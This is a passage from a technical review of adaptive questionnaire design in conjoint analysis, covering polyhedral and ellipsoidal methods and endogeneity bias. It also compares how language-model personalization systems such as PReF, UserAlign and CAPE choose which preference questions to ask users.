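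Selecting questions only for choice balance leads to pairs of near-identical options, which reveal almost nothing about a person's preferences. Suppose two responses are identical except that one is ten words longer. Ana picks the shorter one 51 percent of the time, which is almost perfect balance, but $d$ is only 0.1, so the information about her weight on length is $0.25\times0.01=0.0025$. With a gap of 500 words, she picks the shorter one 92 percent of the time, and the information is about 1.75, or 700 times as much.

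The solution is to combine large differences that offset each other. If one response is 300 words longer than another but cites sources, Ana's dislike of length cancels her liking for sources, so the choice is balanced even though the responses differ a lot.

### Designs that are the same for everyone

In an orthogonal design, the attributes vary independently across the profiles, and everyone usually answers the same questions. This design is most efficient when all part-worths are zero, because every option is then equally likely to be chosen. The more strongly people care about the attributes, the more predictable the answers to some of its questions become.

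Aggregate customization uses a pretest to correct this. The researcher estimates average part-worths from a small group, then changes the orthogonal design step by step. The researcher can relabel an attribute's levels throughout the survey, for instance by exchanging "red" and "blue", or swap a level between two profiles in the same question. Each change is kept if it reduces the determinant of the expected covariance matrix, which measures how large a region of part-worths would remain plausible. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, cite an example by Joel Huber and Klaus Zwerina in which such changes raised efficiency by 33 percent and increased the number of balanced pairs from 0 to 11 out of 15.

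These questions suit the average person. If the average user resembles Ana, the pair in which one response is 300 words longer but cites sources is a good question. A user who dislikes length as much as Ana does but has a weight of −2 on sources would choose the longer response only 3 times in 100. For that user $p(1-p)$ is 0.03, about a ninth of its value for Ana. The researcher has to adapt the questions to each person to keep them balanced for everyone.

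### Cutting down the region of possible tastes

*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) treats each answer as a cut through the space of possible part-worths, the weights a person puts on each feature. Suppose a user likes sources, warmth and saving 100 words, so all three weights are nonnegative. Only their relative sizes matter, so we can make them sum to 100, and the possible combinations then form a triangle. The first question offers a response that cites sources and an equally long one that is warm instead. If the user picks the one with sources, the weight on sources must be at least as large as the weight on warmth, which rules out half the triangle.

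The center of gravity of the remaining half has weights of 50 on sources, 17 on warmth and 33 on brevity. A good next question asks the user to choose between sources and a combination of warmth and brevity, because both options are worth 50 at those weights. Either answer rules out half of the remaining region.

With more attributes the triangle becomes a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. A cut through its center can still be a poor one. If the region is long and thin, cutting it lengthwise leaves a region that is just as long, so the combination of part-worths about which the researcher knows least stays as uncertain as before. Toubia and colleagues therefore cut across the longest axis:

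1. The program finds the region's analytic center, the point with the largest geometric mean of distances to the boundaries.
2. It approximates the region by an ellipsoid around that center and finds the ellipsoid's longest axis. Finding the longest line through the polyhedron itself would take too long.
3. It follows the axis in both directions to the boundary. The two end points are sets of part-worths that fit every answer so far but differ greatly from each other.
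4. For each end point, it finds the profile that a person with those part-worths would like best within a budget. Each attribute level costs its part-worth at the center. Both profiles use up nearly the whole budget, so they are worth about the same at the center, and the cut passes close to it.
5. The respondent chooses, and the program removes the part of the region that contradicts the choice.

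If step 4 produces the same profile twice, the program tries another budget. For questions with four options, it uses the four end points of the two longest axes.

Suppose choosing option $j$ would leave a fraction $\pi_j$ of the region, and the respondent chooses it with probability $\pi_j$. The expected fraction left is then $\sum_{j=1}^J\pi_j^2$, which is smallest when all the fractions are equal. In that case, each question with four options leaves a quarter of the remaining region, and twelve questions leave about one part in 17 million of the original.

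That calculation assumes people never make errors. Under this assumption, the size of $d$ doesn't matter, because people always pick the better option, however slight the difference. When people do err, small differences affect their choices much less, and a cut that is perfect under the assumption may provide little information.

### Where polyhedral questions helped

Toubia and colleagues simulated 1,000 respondents in each of four conditions, which combined accurate or noisy answers with large or small differences in taste between respondents. Products had four attributes with four levels each, and each respondent answered 16 questions with four options. The best level of an attribute had an average part-worth of 3 in the accurate conditions and 0.5 in the noisy ones, where response error therefore mattered far more. The table gives the error in the part-worths estimated by hierarchical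 Bayes, as a fraction of their average size.

| Questions | Accurate, varied tastes | Accurate, similar tastes | Noisy, varied tastes | Noisy, similar tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.595 | 0.446 | 0.892 | 1.027 |
| Orthogonal | 0.815 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.964 |
| Aggregate customization | 0.611 | 0.769 | 0.883 | 1.018 |
| Polyhedral | 0.570 | 0.418 | 0.928 | 1.033 |

Polyhedral questions gave the lowest error when answers were accurate and the highest when they were noisy. When answers were noisy and tastes were similar, the orthogonal design was best, because asking people different questions could help little and each adaptation depended on unreliable answers.

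Even in the accurate conditions, polyhedral questions did only about as well as random ones. They predicted 62.6 percent of new choices when tastes varied, against 62.7 percent for random questions, and 76.1 percent when tastes were similar, against 75.0 percent. Most of their apparent gain came from comparison with the orthogonal design, which did badly in both accurate conditions. Toubia and colleagues suggest that random questions benefit from differing between respondents, which gives hierarchical Bayes more varied information about the population.

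They also used the method in a real survey of 354 potential students to help a business school redesign its executive programs. Each person answered 12 questions about programs with eight attributes, which meant estimating 18 part-worths per person. Estimates from a person's earlier answers predicted later ones correctly almost exactly one time in four, the same rate as guessing, so the questions were balanced as intended. The school used only one way of choosing questions, so the survey could not show whether another would have led to better predictions of people's choices.

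### When an early answer is wrong

Ben's weights of 2.5 on sources, 1.0 on warmth and 0.5 on saving 100 words become 62.5, 25 and 12.5 when scaled to sum to 100. When asked to choose between sources and warmth, he picks warmth 18% of the time. If he does so on the first question, the program discards every set of weights in which sources count for more than warmth, including his own. His later answers can't bring the estimate any closer to his weights than about 44, 44 and 12.

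The program never detects a mistaken answer, because every possible answer to its later questions is consistent with the earlier ones. Such mistakes are common. If each answer has an 80 percent chance of matching a person's true preferences, the chance that all 12 answers match is 7 percent. Choice balance makes mistakes more likely, because people are most inconsistent when two options appeal to them about equally.

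*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) changes the probabilities of different parts of the region instead of cutting parts away. It assumes that a person picks the best of $J$ options with probability $\alpha$ and each of the others with probability $(1-\alpha)/(J-1)$. With two options, $\alpha=0.8$ and a question that splits the region evenly, the half that fits the answer gets 80 percent of the probability and the other half keeps 20 percent. Ben's mistake therefore makes the half with his true weights less likely but doesn't rule it out, and later answers can raise its probability again.

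With these numbers, the model is equivalent to treating each answer as reliable with probability 0.6 and as a coin toss with probability 0.4, since $0.6+0.4/2=0.8$. Each possible set of reliable answers has its own polyhedron, so sixteen answers give 65,536 polyhedra. To avoid a delay, the program starts with the most probable polyhedra and stops after a second. It averages their centers, weighted by probability, and finds the direction that best matches their longest axes.

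This framework can also start from an informative prior instead of treating all part-worths as equally likely. In the simulations, Toubia and colleagues approximated a normal prior with three nested boxes, so that probability was highest near the middle.

A constant $\alpha$ is unrealistic because respondents make more errors when the options are close. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from pretest data and found that accuracy barely changed over a wide range of values. Accuracy fell only when $\alpha$ implied almost no errors or almost random answers.

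### Eight questions per person

The 2007 simulations again used four attributes with four levels each, but each person answered only eight questions. The noisy conditions were less noisy than in 2004, so the two papers' figures are not comparable. The table again gives the errors of hierarchical Bayes estimates.

| Questions | Accurate, varied tastes | Accurate, similar tastes | Noisy, varied tastes | Noisy, similar tastes |
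|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.583 | 0.489 | 0.669 | 0.645 |
| Orthogonal | 0.562 | 0.450 | 0.644 | 0.604 |
| Aggregate customization | 0.514 | 0.404 | 0.610 | 0.597 |
| Polyhedral | 0.497 | 0.441 | 0.599 | 0.630 |
| Polyhedral with response error | 0.487 | 0.438 | 0.586 | 0.612 |
| Polyhedral with response error and informative prior | 0.448 | 0.392 | 0.584 | 0.595 |

When answers were accurate and tastes varied, the best adaptive questions gave an error of 0.448, which was 23 percent lower than with random questions (0.583) and 13 percent lower than with aggregate customization. When answers were noisy and tastes were similar, the best adaptive questions were statistically tied with both the orthogonal design and aggregate customization.

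The informative prior made the biggest difference when answers were accurate. However, Toubia and colleagues built it from the same distribution that generated the simulated respondents, and they gave aggregate customization the true average part-worths. In a real survey, both the prior and the averages would come from a pretest and contain errors.

They also compared hierarchical Bayes with analytic-center estimation, which uses the center of the remaining region as the estimate. Hierarchical Bayes was significantly more accurate in three of the four conditions. In the noisy condition with similar tastes, the two methods tied when analytic-center estimation allowed for response error and used an informative prior.

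The estimation method mattered more than the choice of questions. When respondents had varied tastes and answered randomly chosen questions accurately, switching from the basic analytic center method to hierarchical Bayes cut the error from 0.887 to 0.583. Then switching from random questions to the best adaptive ones reduced the error by less than half that amount. A researcher who can make only one improvement should start with the population prior used in hierarchical Bayes.

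### The wine study

Toubia and colleagues tested the methods on 2,255 subscribers to wine newsletters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The sponsors wanted to know whether people would accept screw caps on fine wine. The wines varied in five attributes (closure, type, origin, winery and price), each with four levels.

Each person answered two sets of 12 questions, and each question showed four wines. A different method designed the first ten questions in each set, and the last two were random holdouts. In one comparison, 527 people answered polyhedral and orthogonal questions. In the other, 1,728 people answered questions from aggregate customization and from a probabilistic polyhedral method that allowed for response error but used no informative prior. A pretest of 66 people supplied the average part-worths and the error rate.

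Afterwards, respondents ranked six cases of wine, with a 1 in 200 chance of winning one worth $100. For legal reasons, the ranking was hypothetical for the Australians. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual rankings, averaged over the estimation methods.

| Respondents | Polyhedral version | Polyhedral | Alternative design | Alternative | Significant at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
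| Australia | Without response error | 0.492 | Orthogonal | 0.445 | Yes |
| New Zealand | Without response error | 0.429 | Orthogonal | 0.405 | No |
| Australia and New Zealand | Without response error | 0.468 | Orthogonal | 0.430 | No ($p<0.07$) |
| Australia | With response error | 0.498 | Aggregate customization | 0.470 | No |
| New Zealand | With response error | 0.457 | Aggregate customization | 0.411 | Yes |
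| Australia and New Zealand | With response error | 0.483 | Aggregate customization | 0.449 | Yes ($p<0.02$) |
| United States | With response error | 0.300 | Aggregate customization | 0.293 | No |

All the American respondents were in the comparison with aggregate customization. Across everyone in that comparison, the advantage of polyhedral questions narrowly missed significance ($p<0.06$). Adaptive questions thus did somewhat better outside the United States and made almost no difference within it. Americans' choices were also the hardest to predict. This would fit the simulations if Americans answered less consistently, but the newsletters may have attracted different kinds of readers. A programming error led to a small direct test of the two polyhedral versions, in which the one that allowed for response error did better, but not significantly.

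Hierarchical Bayes again mattered more than the choice of questions. Its average correlation was 0.411, against 0.350 for the basic analytic center, and it did significantly better than every version of analytic-center estimation. Adding a population prior to the analytic center raised the basic version's correlation significantly, to 0.361. Allowing for response error gave 0.366, but the improvement was not significant overall.

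The choice of questions could still affect a business decision. The sponsors' forecast of market share for screw-cap wines with a $10 discount was 44.3 percent using aggregate customization and 39.8 percent using probabilistic polyhedral questions. The difference was significant, but nobody observed the real share, so we don't know which forecast was better.

### How much balance to trade for a larger difference

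A full Bayesian method, which needs no polyhedra, works out for every possible question how each answer would change the distribution of part-worths. It then picks the question with the largest expected information gain. This is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. The obstacle is computing time, because 12 yes-or-no attributes give 4,096 profiles and over eight million pairs, and each answer requires an integral over 12 part-worths.

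Sauré and Vielma (2019), in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, make this fast enough for a live survey. They describe the current beliefs by a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, whose regions of plausible part-worths are ellipsoids. After each answer, they replace the updated distribution with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. Calculating these takes only one-dimensional integrals, because a comparison measures a single combination of part-worths.

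The information formula gives a close approximation to what they minimize. A new comparison changes the inverse covariance from $\Sigma^{-1}$ to $\Sigma^{-1}+p(1-p)dd^\top$. Taking determinants gives

$$\det\Sigma_{\text{new}}=\frac{\det\Sigma}{1+p(1-p)\,d^\top\Sigma d},\qquad p=\sigma(d\cdot\mu)$$

The determinant is proportional to the squared volume of the ellipsoid, and the entropy falls by half the logarithm of the denominator. The term $d^\top\Sigma d$ is the variance of the utility difference between the two options under current beliefs. It is large when the options differ a lot on attributes the researcher is uncertain about. The polyhedral method uses rules of thumb to pursue choice balance and a cut across the longest axis. This formula includes both and gives the exact trade-off between them.

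Suppose a new user's expected weights are −0.5 per hundred words, 1.0 for warmth and 0.5 for sources, with variances of 0.25, 1 and 1 and no correlations.

| Comparison | Chance of picking the first response | Variance of utility difference | Determinant left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten words shorter, against an otherwise identical response | 51% | 0.0025 | 99.9% |
| Warm with sources, against plain without sources | 82% | 2 | 77% |
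| Warm without sources, against plain with sources | 62% | 2 | 68% |
| Warm and 200 words longer without sources, against plain with sources | 38% | 3 | 59% |

The most balanced comparison is useless because its options hardly differ. The last comparison is no more balanced than the one above it, but it reduces the determinant further because it also tests the uncertain weight on length.

Sauré and Vielma's program chose each question in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. They simulated 100 people per condition and compared the ellipsoidal method with both polyhedral versions and with a method that assumes a fixed fraction of answers are wrong. In the noisy condition with varied tastes, the ellipsoidal method was 75 percent accurate on new choices after eight questions, compared with 71 percent for the probabilistic polyhedral method and 69 percent for the original polyhedral method. After 16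 questions, the figures were 82, 76 and 74 percent.

Part of this advantage came from better estimation, since each method used its own estimates. When Sauré and Vielma applied the same Bayesian estimators to every method's questions, the ellipsoidal questions still performed better. The ellipsoidal method was worse at predicting market shares, especially after few questions, so it suits researchers who care more about individuals than totals. The comparison included only adaptive methods, so it doesn't measure how much adaptive questions improve on random ones.

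All these methods choose each question as if it were the last. They also aim for accurate part-worths, which may not be the researcher's goal. In *Adaptive Questionnaires for Direct Identification of Optimal Product Design*, Ren and Scott (2018) look for the most profitable product instead. They divide the space of part-worths into regions in which the same product is best, and choose questions to find the right region. Once they know which region a group of consumers belongs to, estimating the group's part-worths more precisely doesn't change which product is best. Near a boundary, however, even a small error can lead to the wrong product. When answers had little noise, this method identified the best product more reliably than methods that aimed for accurate part-worths, although its part-worth estimates were worse.

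### When questions depend on earlier errors

Adaptive questions depend on a person's earlier answers, including the mistakes in them. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a program Sawtooth released in 1985, asks which of two products a person prefers and by how much, and chooses pairs it predicts the person will like about equally. Hauser and Toubia found that this dependence on earlier answers biases the program's results.

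Suppose a person's true weights are 2 on sources and 1 on warmth. The program asks how much more the person values sources than warmth. The correct answer is 1, but the person is equally likely to overstate or understate it by 2, so they answer 3 or −1. The program then asks for whichever weight looks smaller, and the person reports it without error.

| First answer | Weight measured next | Estimate for sources | Estimate for warmth |
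|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Warmth (1) | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | Sources (2) | 2 | 3 |
| Average | | 3 | 2 |

Both averages are too high, by 50 percent for sources and 100 percent for warmth. If the program always measured warmth second, the estimate for sources would be 4 or 0, which averages to the correct value of 2. The bias arises because the error in the first answer affects which question the program chooses second. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize.

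In their simulation of a survey with ten attributes, the estimated part-worths were 11 to 18 percent too high, with the largest proportional error for the least important attribute. When they kept the same questions but drew new response errors, the bias disappeared, which confirms the explanation. Balance also brought no benefit, because the information in a numerical answer is proportional to $dd^\top$, without the factor $p(1-p)$. The balanced questions were about 26 percent less efficient than orthogonal ones.

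For choice questions, where balance does add information, Hauser and Toubia found that polyhedral questions were no more biased toward small or large part-worths than orthogonal ones, and were 3 percent more efficient.

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argue that the bias should not concern an analyst who follows the likelihood principle. According to this principle, the likelihood function contains everything that the data reveal about the part-worths. The probability of a whole survey, with questions $q_t$ and answers $y_t$, is

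$$\prod_t P(q_t\mid\text{earlier questions and answers})\;P(y_t\mid q_t,\beta)$$

The program chooses questions based on the recorded answers and has no access to $\beta$, so the first factor does not contain $\beta$ and cancels in Bayes' theorem. The analyst therefore reaches the same conclusions about $\beta$ as if the same questions had been fixed in advance.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different averages. Hauser and Toubia hold a person's true weights constant and average over repeated surveys. A Bayesian holds the answers constant and averages over the weights that could have produced them. If the prior matches the population and the model of response error is correct, Bayesian estimates are right on average across respondents, no matter how the program chose the questions. Among people with the same weights, the estimates can still be too high or too low on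 average, as shrinkage estimates are with fixed questions.

This protection requires the analyst to include every answer that influenced the questions. Suppose one person has weights of 2 on sources and 1 on warmth, another has 1 and 2, and neither makes errors. The program then measures each person's smaller weight, which is 1. An analyst who used only those answers would estimate the average weight as 1 instead of 1.5. Adding the two people's answers to the first question, 1 and −1, recovers both people's weights exactly.

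Hauser and Toubia found that hierarchical Bayes underestimated average part-worths when Adaptive Conjoint Analysis chose the questions. Leaving some answers out of the analysis could cause this, because the program chooses pairs partly from people's direct ratings of the attributes, and an analysis of the pairs alone would omit those ratings. In the wine study, Toubia and colleagues avoided the problem by using respondents' initial ratings both to choose questions and to compute every estimate.

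## Choosing comparisons adaptively for language model users

Several recent systems choose which question to ask a chatbot user next, much as a conjoint program does. Developers usually report how much better the personalized model does than an unpersonalized one, but that figure combines the gain from using the person's answers at all with the gain from choosing good questions. Separating the two requires a second group of users who answer randomly chosen questions, with their preferences estimated by the same method.

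### How PReF picks a pair

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* calls its method PReF. The training data form a matrix $A$ with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. PReF models the probabilities behind these entries as

$$P=\sigma(\Lambda^\top\Phi)$$

where each column of $\Lambda$ holds one user's $K$ weights and each column of $\Phi$ holds the differences in $K$ reward features between the two responses in a pair.

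Because the model multiplies one set of unknowns by another, the fit can get stuck at a poor solution. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition of $A$, which gives the best approximation of $A$ as a product of two matrices of this shape. It trains a network to reproduce the resulting features from the text, then adjusts the network and the user weights together to maximize the likelihood of the recorded choices, with an L2 penalty on the weights. Starting from random values instead made the results vary much more between runs.

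This works best if many users judge the same pairs. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so their comparisons hardly overlap. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o role-play 50 PRISM participants for each pair.

For a new user, the features stay fixed. Let $d_s$ be the difference in features in comparison $s$, and $y_s$ the answer. After $t$ comparisons, PReF finds the weights $\hat w$ that minimize

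$$-\sum_{s=1}^t\log P(y_s\mid w)+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

To choose the next pair, it borrows a confidence region from work on logistic bandits, in which a program learns from yes-or-no feedback on options that it selects itself. With $p_s$ the predicted probability in comparison $s$, the region contains all weights that satisfy

$$(w-\hat w)^\top H\,(w-\hat w)\le\zeta^2,\qquad H=\sum_{s=1}^t p_s(1-p_s)\,d_sd_s^\top+\beta I$$

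$H$ is the total information from the conjoint formula, with $\beta I$ in the place of the prior. PReF scores a candidate pair by how far its utility difference could be from the current prediction:

$$U(d)=\max_{w}\,|(w-\hat w)\cdot d|=\zeta\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1}d}$$

Since $\zeta$ is the same for every pair, PReF picks the pair with the largest $d^\top H^{-1}d$. Among differences of a given length, the best is the eigenvector of $H^{-1}$ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the combination of weights that the user's answers so far have determined least precisely. PReF can use a language model to generate one response with features close to half this vector and another with features close to minus half of it. PReF starts with a random pair, then refits the weights after each of the user's choices and selects the next pair this way.

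The quantity $d^\top H^{-1}d$ is the variance of the utility difference. Sauré and Vielma's determinant formula also includes this variance, but multiplies it by $p(1-p)$ for the new question. PReF omits that factor, so it ignores choice balance. The new user from the earlier example has expected weights of −0.5 per hundred words, 1.0 for warmth and 0.5 for sources, with variances of 0.25, 1 and 1.

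| Comparison | Chance of picking the first response | Variance of utility difference | Determinant left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm with sources and 200 words shorter, against plain without sources | 92% | 3 | 83% |
| Warm and 200 words longer without sources, against plain with sources | 38% | 3 | 59% |

PReF's rule gives these two comparisons the same score, although the answer to the first is nearly certain in advance.

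### What PReF gained

The main test used 84 simulated users, played by GPT-4o. Each had two traits drawn from seven opposed pairs, such as verbose or concise.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper reports these figures as win rates over the unpersonalized model in its caption, but as AUC in its text. AUC measures how reliably a model ranks preferred responses above rejected ones. Chance is 50 percent for both measures. PReF and VPL were tied after five answers, but only PReF kept improving after ten.

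With fewer than ten answers per user, PReF's AUC was 10 to 15 percent higher than that of a single reward model for everyone. PReF also needed only 15 adaptive questions to reach the accuracy that took more than 40 random ones. Adaptive questions had a much smaller advantage over random ones in conjoint simulations, possibly because those simulations used hierarchical Bayes, whereas PReF shrinks each user's estimates toward zero. A better prior might let PReF do well with fewer random questions.

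The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers, graduate students and postdocs at Harvard and MIT, and report results for 25. Each volunteer compared pairs of responses to 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and used the volunteer's choices to estimate their weights. In the other 15, the volunteer compared a GPT-4o response with a revision of it that suited those weights. Volunteers preferred the revision 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 77 percent. Some picked it almost every time, and others were close to indifferent.

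This study had no group that answered random questions, so it can't show whether PReF's choice of questions helped. It also had no revisions tailored to the average volunteer or to a different volunteer, so some of the 67 percent may reflect changes that most people would like.

### Searching for one good answer

PReF's weights apply to any later prompt. UserAlign, which Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, introduce, looks only for the best response to the question the user has just asked. A language model writes a fixed pool of 20 responses, half of them aimed at different interests the user might have. A pretrained network turns each response into 64 numbers, and UserAlign assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of them. Each round has three steps:

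1. UserAlign fits weights to the answers so far and takes the response with the highest predicted utility as the leader.
2. It works out how far each other response could beat the leader under any weights that remain possible, and shows the user the strongest challenger next to the leader.
3. The user chooses, and UserAlign updates the set of possible weights. It stops when no challenger could win by more than a set margin.

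Uncertainty about the weights matters only if it could change which option is best, as in Ren and Scott's search for the most profitable product.

A theoretical version of UserAlign keeps all weights whose total log-loss is within an allowance of the best fit. This guarantees that the true weights will probably stay in the set. But with 64 features and ten answers, the allowance is about 690, while no permitted weights can have a total loss above about 31, so the answers rule out no weights. The practical version therefore treats every answer as correct and discards all weights that contradict it.

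The original polyhedral method used the same cut, and one mistaken answer can again eliminate the user's true weights. The program is unlikely to detect the mistake, because ten answers about 64 weights almost never contradict one another. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption that answers are correct by arguing that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session on one task.

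They tested the choice of questions on real people, which PReF's developers did not do. They recruited 960 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who asked for either food suggestions or images. Each image request had a pool of 40 images. The table shows, for participants who followed their own tastes, the percentage who preferred the final selection to the model's default response.

| Task | Comparisons | Random response from the pool | Selection after random comparisons | UserAlign |
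|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 43.8 | 73.3 | 79.2 |
| Food | 10 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 85.8 |
| Images | 10 | 42.3 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| Images | 20 | 42.3 | 79.2 | 82.4 |

Using people's answers to random comparisons raised the win rate by 30 to 37 points. Letting UserAlign choose the comparisons added another 2 to 9 points, but none of these four additional gains is significant on its own, given standard errors of 3 to 4 points on each figure. The additional gain was 6 to 11 points for other participants, who played a persona that the researchers described to them. People playing a simple part may answer more consistently, which would fit the conjoint finding that adaptive questions work best when answers contain little noise.

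Individual taste does not account for all of the 30 to 37 points, because some responses in a pool are probably better for nearly everyone, and a few comparisons are enough to find them. To measure the part due to taste, the study would have needed a group that received the most popular response in each pool.

Sessions lasted 7.5 minutes on average, which is a long time for one dinner suggestion. UserAlign also starts from scratch at the user's next question.

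### Asking about criteria

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system that asks users to rate how much they want a quality such as storytelling, on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than compare responses. This is close to the self-explicated method, except that CAPE also uses data from other people. It uses 15 criteria for each task, but a simulated user cares about only two to four of them. For a user who cares about three, five random questions would find one of those three on average, so CAPE has to infer the rest.

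It does so with complete preference profiles from training users. For each criterion $c$, it fits a Bayesian linear regression that predicts the user's preference $v_c$ from answers about other criteria:

$$v_c=\beta_c\cdot z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The vector $z$ records which criteria the user has answered questions about and the answers. If people who dislike a conversational tone tend to want formal definitions, an answer about tone changes the prediction about definitions. Hierarchical Bayes makes the same kind of inference through its covariance matrix. After five questions, CAPE passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

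The researchers compared five ways of choosing questions. One chose criteria at random. Another picked the criterion with the most uncertain prediction, and a third picked the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the other criteria. The last two were randomized versions of these adaptive rules that favored criteria with high scores. GPT-4.1 then judged, on a 1 to 5 scale, how well the responses matched the simulated users' preferences.

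| Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.43 | 4.36 | 4.34 | 4.32 |
| Best adaptive rule | 4.44 | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Worst adaptive rule | 4.44 | 4.33 | 4.34 | 4.31 |

The four adaptive rules differed by at most 0.04, about as much as results varied between trials. Choosing questions at random was 0.01 behind the best rule in all four subjects and beat the worst rule in two of them.

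Personalizing had a clearer effect. On a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response written with the user's true profile, responses written with the average profile scored 72 to 82, depending on the subject. CAPE scored 77 to 87, a gain of 4 to 6 points, so most of the improvement over a generic response came from knowing what people usually want for that kind of task. When the researchers removed the correlations between criteria, asking questions improved very little on the average profile. The belief model, which turns a few answers into a full profile, therefore contributed far more than the choice of questions. By another measure, five adaptive questions closed 24 percent of the remaining gap and five random ones closed 21 percent, so choosing questions adaptively saves each user about one question.

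The way CAPE measures uncertainty may be one reason for the small differences. The variance of its prediction for criterion $c$ is $z^\top\Sigma_c z+\sigma^2$, where $\Sigma_c$ describes uncertainty about the regression weights, which come from the training users. The term $\sigma^2$ covers differences between people who gave the same answers, and it stays constant however many questions a user has answered. The variance therefore provides little information about which answer would reveal most about this particular user. Another belief model might provide more.

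Bose and colleagues also trained a language model with reinforcement learning to choose the questions. The model scored 55 to 76 on the same scale, below the average profile in three of the four subjects. On mathematics problems, it learned to ask every user the same questions.

### Comparing selection rules on a shared reward model

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) compares more selection rules, but for a single reward model that serves everyone. Its results therefore measure the gain over random questions, with no gain from personalizing included. Zhao and Jun used recorded choices from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses and fitted a linear reward to features from a frozen language model, adding 50 labels at a time.

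- Uncertainty sampling picks the pair with the smallest predicted utility difference $|d\cdot\hat w|$, which is pure choice balance.
- APO picks the pair with the largest $d^\top H^{-1}d$, as PReF does.
- D-optimal design picks the pair that shrinks the determinant most, the criterion that the ellipsoidal method approximates.
- Zhao and Jun's own greedy rule picks the pair with the largest $D(d)-|d\cdot\hat w|$, where $D(d)$ is half the width of the confidence interval for the utility difference.

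The greedy rule selects pairs whose winner is still in doubt. In the two comparisons from the PReF example, the predicted utility differences are 2.5 and −0.5. If $D$ is two standard deviations, it equals 3.46 for both, so the scores are 0.96 and 2.96. Unlike PReF's rule, the greedy rule clearly favors the second, more balanced comparison.

In theory, the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than the interval-width rule. Suppose there are $K$ pairs, each depending on a different weight, and one pair has a very small true utility difference $\epsilon$. The interval-width rule keeps asking about every pair and needs on the order of $K/\epsilon^2$ labels to find every winner. The greedy rule stops asking about the easy pairs and needs on the order of $K+1/\epsilon^2$. With $K=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 1,000 labels against 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

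On the Anthropic data, the greedy rule led to more accurate predictions of new choices than random sampling or any other rule. D-optimal design did well early and then leveled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses. The greedy rule also did best on this test, but its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of its leads over other rules were within the margin of error.

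Other work on shared models is less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested one active selection strategy in online direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on comparisons of its own responses, and found little or no benefit over random sampling. The paper attributes this to modern models' strong priors and varied responses, which leave little for active selection to add.

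The best pairs also depend on what the developer wants to do with the answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) pairs a response that is likely to be very good with one that is likely to be poor, because a language model can learn from the contrast. Such a pair is nearly useless for measuring one person's taste, since almost everyone would choose the same response.

### When the options are texts

A conjoint designer can combine attribute levels almost freely. By contrast, PReF may calculate an ideal difference in features that no pair of real responses has, and UserAlign can only compare responses in its pool. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) first calculate the best question in a continuous space and then, if necessary, look for a suitable pair in a pool. They also model answers as unreliable when two items are either nearly identical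 or entirely dissimilar, whereas the logit model has no penalty for dissimilarity. If readers struggle to compare responses that have little in common, PReF's selection of pairs with large differences will produce noisier answers than its model predicts.

Reading also takes time. Fifteen pairs of 300-word responses total 9,000 words, or almost 40 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. PReF's volunteers saw responses of one short paragraph. People who skim may also choose differently from people who read everything. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats each recorded choice as a measurement of what the person would prefer after taking in all the relevant information, affected by what they paid attention to.

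A selection rule could account for reading time by dividing the expected information by the number of words. In the earlier table of conjoint questions, the best comparison was between a warm response without sources and a plain one with sources that was 200 words shorter. It cut entropy by 0.27, compared with 0.19 when both responses were the same length. But if the shorter responses have 100 words, the user reads 400 words for the unequal pair and 200 for the equal-length pair, so the equal-length pair gives 44 percent more information per word. PReF, UserAlign and CAPE all count questions instead of reading time. CAPE's questions are far quicker to read, although they rely on people knowing what they want.

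Chatbot users also need good answers while the system is still learning their preferences. A survey respondent loses nothing by seeing an unappealing car, but a user who asks about ibuprofen and gets two poor responses has been badly served.

How much a comparison helps also depends on the prompt. Responses to a request to convert miles to kilometers are likely to differ little in warmth, so comparing them provides little information about how much the user values it. PReF's algorithm can choose the prompt as well as the responses, which gives it more varied comparisons, but the user then judges answers to questions they never asked. Ana may want sources for medical advice but not for a recipe, in which case her estimated weight on sources depends on which prompts PReF chose. CAPE addresses this by using different criteria for different tasks.

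### Conjoint tools that these systems leave out

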